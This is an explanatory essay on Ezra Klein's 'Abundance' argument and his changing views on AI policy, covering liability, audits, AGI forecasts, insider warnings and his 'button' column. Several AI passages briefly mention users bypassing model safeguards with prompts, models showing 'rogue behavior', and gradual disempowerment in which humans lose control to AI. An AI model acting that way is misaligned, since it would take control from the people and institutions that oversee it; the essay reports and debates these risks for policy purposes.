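Klein made an early version of the argument of *Abundance* in a September 2021 Times essay, in which he called for "supply-side progressivism". Conservatives had long used "supply-side" for tax cuts meant to encourage production. Klein complained that progressives mostly help people buy things, through housing vouchers, insurance subsidies or tuition aid, and give too little attention to whether there is enough to buy. If 120 families want 100 apartments, vouchers can change which families get an apartment, but 20 will still go without and rents will probably rise. The book originated in "The Scarcity Crisis", an essay that Thompson published in The Atlantic in January 2022.

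In "Abundance", Klein and Thompson propose an "abundance agenda" that would remove legal and procedural obstacles to scientific research and to building housing, energy and transport. Their history begins around 1970, when highways were cutting through city neighborhoods and factories were polluting rivers. Congress and the states responded with laws that made agencies study environmental harm, hear from the public and defend their decisions in court. Klein and Thompson think many of these laws did good, but they argue that liberals kept adding requirements until they were judging government by whether it had followed the process, with too little concern for whether anything got built.

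Housing shows the harm most clearly. Klein told Cowen that poorer Americans used to move to rich areas for better wages, which narrowed the income gap between states. The economists Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag found that high housing costs had since undone much of this. Cities such as San Francisco use zoning and permit rules to limit new homes, so the people who would gain most from living there can't afford to. In energy, the same kinds of review that once stopped polluters can delay the solar farms and power lines that climate policy requires.

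"Abundance" uses Operation Warp Speed, the federal program to develop Covid vaccines, as its main counterexample. The government paid companies to develop vaccines and looked for anything that might slow production, down to the supply of vials. It then gave the shots away. Klein told Cowen that he wanted more policies to combine supply and demand in this way.

### The California train

The best-known failure described in "Abundance" is California's high-speed rail project. In 2008 voters approved almost $10 billion in bonds for a line between Los Angeles and San Francisco, which the state expected to cost about $33 billion and open by 2020. By early 2019 the estimate had reached about $77 billion, and Governor Gavin Newsom narrowed the immediate plan to 171 miles in the Central Valley, from Merced to Bakersfield. In 2024 the rail authority put the cost of the full line at up to $128 billion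 and hoped to run the first trains on the shorter stretch between 2030 and 2033. It did not finish the environmental reviews for the route between Los Angeles and San Francisco until June 2024.

Klein visited the construction and concluded that negotiation was a bigger problem than engineering. The authority had to bargain with landowners, freight railroads and local governments, and many of them could sue. He told Cowen that China had meanwhile built 23,000 miles of high-speed track. He admitted that Chinese officials can move a storage facility without years of lawsuits because they can override people's rights.

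France and Spain are a better comparison, since both are democracies with strong unions and have built fast lines for far less per mile. Their example suggests that Americans could build high-speed rail without giving up their rights. But California's project also had two problems that more permissive laws would not have fixed. The state began construction without knowing where most of the money would come from, and federal stimulus rules pushed it to start in the Central Valley, far from most of the passengers.

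### Corporate power or procedure

"Abundance" was a bestseller and divided the left. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and opponent of monopolies, argued in the Washington Monthly that the book was vague about which rules to remove, generalized from a few big cities and underrated the harm monopolies do. She feared its program could turn into Reagan-style deregulation. Other critics noted that the Koch network's foundation had helped sponsor an abundance conference.

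Critics who blame scarcity on corporate power can make a good case, because a company that dominates a market can profit from scarcity, and zoning reform will not change that. Electricity is the clearest example. In 2021, companies that owned power plants in New England spent more than $20 million campaigning against a transmission line that would bring cheap Canadian hydropower through Maine, and voters rejected it. On this view, a government that wants more energy should confront the companies first.

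Klein and Thompson replied that big companies also operate in Texas, where builders put up far more homes than in California. If corporate greed were the main cause of the housing shortage, they argued, the shortage should be just as bad in Texas. Thompson also checked a claim that large homebuilders were holding back construction in Dallas, and reported that experts whose work the critics had used did not support it. Klein told Cowen that the book was not meant to replace other left-wing goals, such as a child tax credit, which he strongly supports.

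On housing, the authors have the stronger argument, because rules differ between states much more than corporate ownership does. On energy, the two explanations overlap. The power companies in Maine used a public vote to protect their profits, and Klein made a similar point about federal rules that should worry critics of monopolies. He said officials created public comment periods for ordinary citizens, but lobbyists are the ones who know how to use them.

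When Cowen asked which objection troubled him most, Klein said that abundance "does not know what to do about the question of voice". People need some way to tell the government that a project will harm them, but those who come to a hearing about an apartment building already live on the block, while the people who would move in have no reason to know about it. Klein wants to shift the balance between them but could not say exactly how far. Noah Kazis made much the same criticism in the Guardian, writing that the book fails to specify which procedures should go.

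### What changed in law

On June 30, 2025, Newsom signed two bills that weakened the California Environmental Quality Act, the state's 1970 law on environmental review. One exempted most new housing in built-up areas. The other exempted projects such as child care centers, health clinics and some high-speed rail facilities. Newsom mentioned Klein at the signing and said, "It really is about abundance."

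That is good evidence that the book affected how Newsom presented the bills, but supporters of new housing had been working on such laws for years. In 2017 State Senator Scott Wiener got a law passed that made cities with too little new housing approve certain projects faster. In 2018 he tried and failed to legalize apartment buildings near transit across the state. Newsom signed a later version in October 2025, and it took effect in July 2026. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had paid for related work since 2015. The book probably made it easier for an ambitious Democrat to take on environmental groups, but it did not create the coalition that wrote the bills. Homes take so long to build that nobody will be able to measure the effect on rents for some years.

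Members of both parties in the House formed a Build America Caucus in May 2025, and 120 lawmakers joined a new Abundance Elected Network that September. In November, New York City voters voted for measures to speed up housing approvals, but a city commission had started work on them before "Abundance" came out. The Supreme Court limited federal environmental review in May 2025, in a Utah railway case that had been in the courts for years. In December, the House passed a bill, mostly with Republican votes, to shorten those reviews further and restrict lawsuits over them.

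### Abundance in a polarized system

Cowen asked Klein how his two books fit together. Klein called abundance "an effort to recut the line of polarization". He thought the parties had grown less divided over taxes and Obamacare since he wrote "Why We're Polarized", and more divided over whether the political system was legitimate, which he considered a toxic thing to fight about. He would prefer arguments between different kinds of people who want to build, and said he felt some kinship with libertarians and conservatives who want a more capable state.

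Cowen wondered whether this was mainly an elite project that would succeed only where voters had little direct say. Klein conceded that this is "always a little bit true", because many people oppose new buildings near their homes. But he thought that other obstacles had no public support. His example was a public toilet in a San Francisco park, which the city expected to cost $1.7 million after seven or more agencies had been involved. Residents were furious when they found out. Reformers could presumably fix that kind of waste over the agencies' objections without overriding the public.

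The argument of "Why We're Polarized" poses a harder problem for abundance. If abundance becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans will have a reason to block it, and vice versa. California could change its laws because Democrats control the whole state government. Reformers in Congress usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and they also need each party to trust the other to keep its side of a deal. When Klein spoke to Cowen, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was cutting federal agencies with very little public input, an approach the political scientist Steven Teles has called "dark abundance". In December 2025 the Trump administration halted five offshore wind projects already under construction. Two leading Senate Democrats then suspended talks on a bipartisan bill to speed up permits because they no longer trusted the administration to honor the permits it issued.

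## How AI became a recurring subject

Klein took an occasional interest in AI before 2023, and by the autumn of 2026 it was one of his main subjects. He approached it much as he had health care, by asking what the government should do, and he was often frustrated that so few people could tell him.

### Before GPT-4

In October 2018 Vox started Future Perfect, a section based on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited resources. Dylan Matthews, who had worked with Klein on Wonkblog and moved with him to Vox, led the section. Klein had stepped down as editor-in-chief a year earlier. Kelsey Piper, a writer for the section, argued that people should take AI seriously as a threat to humanity, well before most political journalists were covering the subject.

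Klein's early work on AI was a handful of interviews at the Times. In 2021 he talked to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and to Brian Christian, who had written a book about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. He later interviewed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent chatbot skeptic. Klein was also skeptical at the time. Marcus recalled in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI* (2025) that Klein found much of what language models wrote "surprisingly hollow" and compared it to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning text produced with no concern for whether it is true.

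He was much more alarmed by March 2023, when he published a column called "This Changes Everything". That month OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, where the previous model had scored around the 10th. Five days after the release, Klein recorded a spoken essay, *My View on A.I.* (2023). He said the world might be in a brief pause before AI began to change at a rate "far faster than is safe for society". The next episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *Freaked Out?* (2023), was an interview with Piper. They discussed whether the first AI disasters would be small enough to learn from, and whether governments should try to slow the technology down.

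This was a quick change of mind, but the two views are compatible, because a system that produces statements without regard to their truth can still disrupt a society that adopts it too fast.

### Slowing AI by raising the standard

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that address major global problems, Klein said that "we need to pause because you might kill everybody" was a losing position in politics. Elon Musk and other technology leaders had recently signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Klein preferred that governments make companies meet a standard before releasing a product, which would slow them down by forcing them to do better work.

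Klein's main example was interpretability, the ability to explain how a system arrives at its answers. Senator Chuck Schumer had put explainability into his framework for AI legislation even though people had told him it might be impossible. Klein thought supporters could win a political fight for a requirement so strict that no major system of the time would meet it.

A standard that nobody can meet amounts to a pause. Companies would quickly point this out, and Congress would have to either keep a de facto ban or weaken the rule. Klein admitted that interpretability might be too hard and said that easier standards could serve the same purpose.

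His second idea, liability, is more practical. Klein wanted to hold AI developers responsible for harms they should reasonably have predicted, much as a microwave oven's manufacturer may owe you a lot if the oven explodes because a child pressed all the buttons, but owes you nothing if someone hits you with it. A company would then want records of impressive safety testing to show a court. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to help much with biological weapons. If they became good enough, he said, it would be negligent to release them while users could still bypass their safeguards with prompts.

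Courts can apply this kind of liability rule without fully understanding how a model works. But they act only after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, so liability would be least effective against catastrophic risks, which were the main concern of Klein's guests.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, also asked about having outside auditors test models before release. Klein liked the idea but was "far from convinced that we understand these models well enough to audit them". He worried that companies would cite a passed audit as evidence of safety when it showed little.

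Klein expected Congress to act only after something went wrong, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous online scam. He thought people who wanted good rules should have detailed proposals ready and get to know the officials who would need them. He said a think tank report might have only seven readers, but five of them could be congressional staff working on the issue.

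### The Buchanan interview

On March 4, 2025, Klein introduced an episode of his podcast, The Ezra Klein Show, by saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a couple of years away. The episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, defined AGI as an AI system that can beat humans at almost any cognitive task. Klein was repeating what people in AI labs, researchers and former White House officials had told him. Many of them had been calling him for months. They had shortened their estimates to two or three years, which meant that AGI would arrive during Donald Trump's term, and they thought the country was not ready.

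One of the callers was Ben Buchanan, the former top AI adviser in Joe Biden's White House. Klein invited him because he had been at the center of AI policy and did not work for a lab. They talked about jobs, competition with China, safety and the government's own use of AI. Buchanan thought the United States had to stay ahead because AGI would bring great economic, military and intelligence advantages. He also warned that unchecked use of AI could erode people's rights, and argued that safety rules had been good for the early railroads.

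Toward the end, Klein lost patience. He said officials would tell him that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, but when he asked what to do about it, "things get a little hazy". The Biden administration had relied on voluntary measures and asked companies for little more than safety data. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, attacked it anyway. Klein wondered whether the two sides differed only in tone.

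Buchanan answered that officials needed "intellectual humility" and could expect AGI soon, based on the trend, without having a 14-point plan for 2027. He made an exception for export controls on advanced chips, which he thought were clearly worth having early because they gave the United States more time. The administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute so that its successors would have some expertise to draw on. A commenter in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, titled *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, found this absurd and wrote that officials who really believed the forecast would be trying to nationalize the labs or ban the work.

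Buchanan was right that someone can see a change coming without knowing how best to respond. But that uncertainty is a weak excuse for relying on voluntary measures, because neither of the rules Klein had proposed in 2023 required anyone to know when AGI would arrive.

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist who had once worked for Klein, focused on the same gap in his response, *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (2025). He observed that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asked what that would mean in practice.

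Marcus rejected the forecast itself. He put the chance of AGI within two or three years at "almost zero", because AI systems still lacked abilities he had listed in a 2001 book, such as applying an abstract rule reliably to unfamiliar cases and keeping track of facts without inventing them. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5 to mixed reviews after more than two years of expensive work. Marcus complained that Klein had mentioned none of this and had relied mostly on insiders, whose companies needed investors to believe AGI was near. He also took Buchanan's remark about humility as a rebuke to Klein's certainty. Klein emailed him to say Buchanan had probably meant uncertainty about policy, not timing, and Marcus conceded that Klein might be right.

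The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cited the interview in a chapter on who benefits from talk of AGI. The institute argued that such talk makes the industry's plans look inevitable and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The chapter also associated Klein with the view that the government would have to be taken apart and rebuilt for AGI.

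That last point is unfair to Klein. On March 7, three days after the episode came out, he told Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that he did not accept AGI as a justification for Elon Musk's mass firings of federal workers. He wanted officials to decide what an AI system was for, and to see it working, before they fired anyone to make room for it. He also expected AI to create work in some places. If it identified many more promising drugs, for example, the government would have to make it easier to test them on animals and people. In the Buchanan interview, he had complained about inaction rather than excusing it. Marcus had a stronger case when he complained that Klein had spent very little time on whether the forecast was true.

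### The forecast in December 2026

Two to three years from March 2025 is between March 2027 and March 2028, so it is too early to say whether the insiders were right, but AI has come much closer to what they predicted. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model had reached 41.3 percent. AI has also done original work that Marcus did not expect so soon. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse", a specialist who had worked on the problem for years said that the proof used a completely new construction.

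An agent that falls short on more than half of ordinary freelance projects does not meet the episode's definition of AGI, but Marcus's "almost zero" now looks far too confident.

Later events have supported Klein's complaint about policy. By December 2025 the Trump administration was selling advanced chips to China, which weakened the one measure Buchanan had been sure about. On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force on superintelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

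### Markets, children and jobs

In December 2025 Klein gave a long interview, *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.* (2025), to Andy Mills of The Last Invention, a podcast series about AI. He said he took the risk of human extinction seriously but did not think it was the right place to start. He did not believe in a "fast takeoff", in which a system improves itself into a superintelligence within days or months, because he saw too many practical obstacles. He had also noticed that claims about extinction become less convincing as people get used to AI; he had just sent ChatGPT a photo of his messy desk and found its advice on tidying it "incredibly helpful".

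Klein said that the alignment problem "is first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations". He was more worried about the people building AI, who have to beat their competitors before they can think about everyone else, than about what happens inside a model, which is the focus of most discussions of alignment. Policymakers told him they wanted AI to be fast, safe and American. They had decided that AI would be safe only if America developed it before China, so they chose speed over safety whenever the two conflicted.

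Klein wanted governments to begin with problems they could already see. His clearest proposal was to verify users' ages and set strict rules for AI companions that children use. He argued that a country that could not agree to keep unregulated chatbots away from seven-year-olds would not agree on how to prevent extinction. He also wanted better testing of new models and more information about what was happening inside the labs.

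Mills asked Klein about the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that fear stifled nuclear power and could do the same to AI. Klein agreed that nuclear power was overregulated but blamed accidents such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which frightened people into demanding a clampdown. He thought that leaving AI unregulated was the surest way to provoke another. This is a good warning about AI, but accidents were not the only cause of nuclear power's decline. American utilities were already canceling reactors before Three Mile Island because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

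His views on work varied more. He told Mills that some job loss was hardly arguable, because companies would want to replace some workers with a technology that imitates them and never sleeps. In February 2026 he interviewed Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about AI agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of just answering questions. The Ezra Klein Show called their arrival a turning point but noted that it was not yet clear whether they made people meaningfully more productive. In May he said he doubted that a job apocalypse was coming. This was a calmer view than many of his guests held, but it is consistent with what he told Mills, since AI can eliminate many jobs without causing mass unemployment.

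Later that month he wrote a column about what the public could gain from AI. According to an AI-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), Klein thought public debate had concentrated on preventing harm and neglected the benefits, which would require deliberate investment in data, financing and computing power. This was close to the abundance agenda and fit his earlier comments to Mills about clean energy. He had told Mills that the country already knew it needed more power lines, and that he had never heard a good explanation of how AI would get them built.

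### Whether insiders are reliable witnesses

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that nearly everyone there and at OpenAI thought there was a decent chance their systems could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Merchant (2026) answered in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* that AI will not exterminate humanity and that what the big technology companies are already doing is bad enough. But he thought the fear might help the movement against those companies.

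Klein's interviews that autumn were darker than his columns in May. Bill Gates told him that alarm about AI had not gone far enough. Gates expected catastrophic cyberattacks, bioterrorism and mass job loss unless the government acted, and called the idea that the industry could regulate itself "insane". Klein wrote in the notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I.* (2026) that he was struck by how afraid Gates seemed.

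Klein then interviewed David Robinson, who had just resigned from OpenAI. Robinson had led the team that wrote the company's public safety documents. He had doubted the warnings about catastrophe when he joined in 2023, but after three years he could no longer rule one out. He wanted the government to regulate advanced AI as strictly as aviation or nuclear power.

Josh Marshall, the founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, had been looking for someone like Robinson, who had seen the work from inside but did not come from Silicon Valley. Writing there in *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), he found Robinson useful but suspected that nobody can spend three years at a company without absorbing many of its assumptions. He thought he could hear some of them in how Robinson and Klein talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". Marshall also doubted that alignment was a coherent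 goal, since people do not agree on what human values are.

Marshall's suspicion is reasonable and harder to answer than the charge that insiders are just selling something. Robinson and Coxon had quit, so they had less reason to promote their former employers, but people don't lose the beliefs they formed at a company by leaving it. It helps to separate what insiders have seen from what they predict. Robinson is a good witness to how OpenAI tests and documents its models. Nobody has experience of human extinction, so an engineer's estimate of its probability deserves much less weight. This may not matter much for regulation because, as Marshall pointed out, strict safety rules make sense whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the people building it are just reckless.

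Klein presented an opposing view on October 9, when he interviewed the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species, and think past technologies are a good guide to managing it.

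### "Would You Press This Button?"

Nine days later Klein published a column that was more about what people might lose, even if AI worked well, than about policy. The psychologist and legal scholar Mark Fondacaro described it in detail in *Would I Press the AI Button?* (2026), a reply he published that week. Klein asked readers to imagine a button that would bring them new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery. In exchange, China would get so far ahead that readers would barely understand their world and could never take back control. Klein then replaced China with AI and leaned toward not pressing the button.

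Klein's most personal example was his father, a mathematician. OpenAI's systems had solved the central problems of his father's field in an afternoon. The company had released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts at once, and a new Association for Human Mathematics protested that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Klein had never been able to follow his father's mathematics, but some person always could, and he feared a world in which nobody could.

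Klein called the wider danger gradual disempowerment, the loss of human control through many small, reasonable decisions to hand tasks to AI. Companies and governments that refuse to hand over decisions lose to those that hand them over. This could happen even if every system did what its designers intended. Klein had described the same process to Mills ten months earlier, when he imagined large parts of society slipping out of human control within a few decades. In the column, he also drew on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's argument that people want recognition and struggle as well as comfort. Klein wrote that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity".

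Fondacaro thought this was how things looked from the top. Most people have always lived among machines and institutions they do not understand. Regulators license MRI scanners, courts hold manufacturers liable, and professions set standards, so patients don't need to learn physics for the scanners to be controlled. On this view, control belongs to institutions, and people feel in charge of their lives when those institutions respond to them. Fondacaro also cited a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players over 71 years, which found that players made better decisions and tried more new moves after AI programs surpassed the best humans.

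He was right that control does not require everyone to understand everything, and mathematics is a better example of this than Go. A proof-checking program can confirm that an AI's proof is correct even if no mathematician can follow it. But few public decisions can be checked in a similar way. The institutions that control MRI scanners depend on experts who understand the machines. If no expert could understand an AI system's reasoning, regulators would have to judge the system by its results or ask another AI. Klein had raised this difficulty in 2023, when he doubted that auditors understood the models well enough to audit them.

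Fondacaro also wrote that Klein never examined the markets that push companies to give up control. That may be a fair criticism of the column, but Klein had told Mills that the alignment problem began with markets. Klein and Fondacaro both want stronger institutions, but they disagree about whether those institutions could still do their job if nobody inside them understood the systems they were supposed to control.
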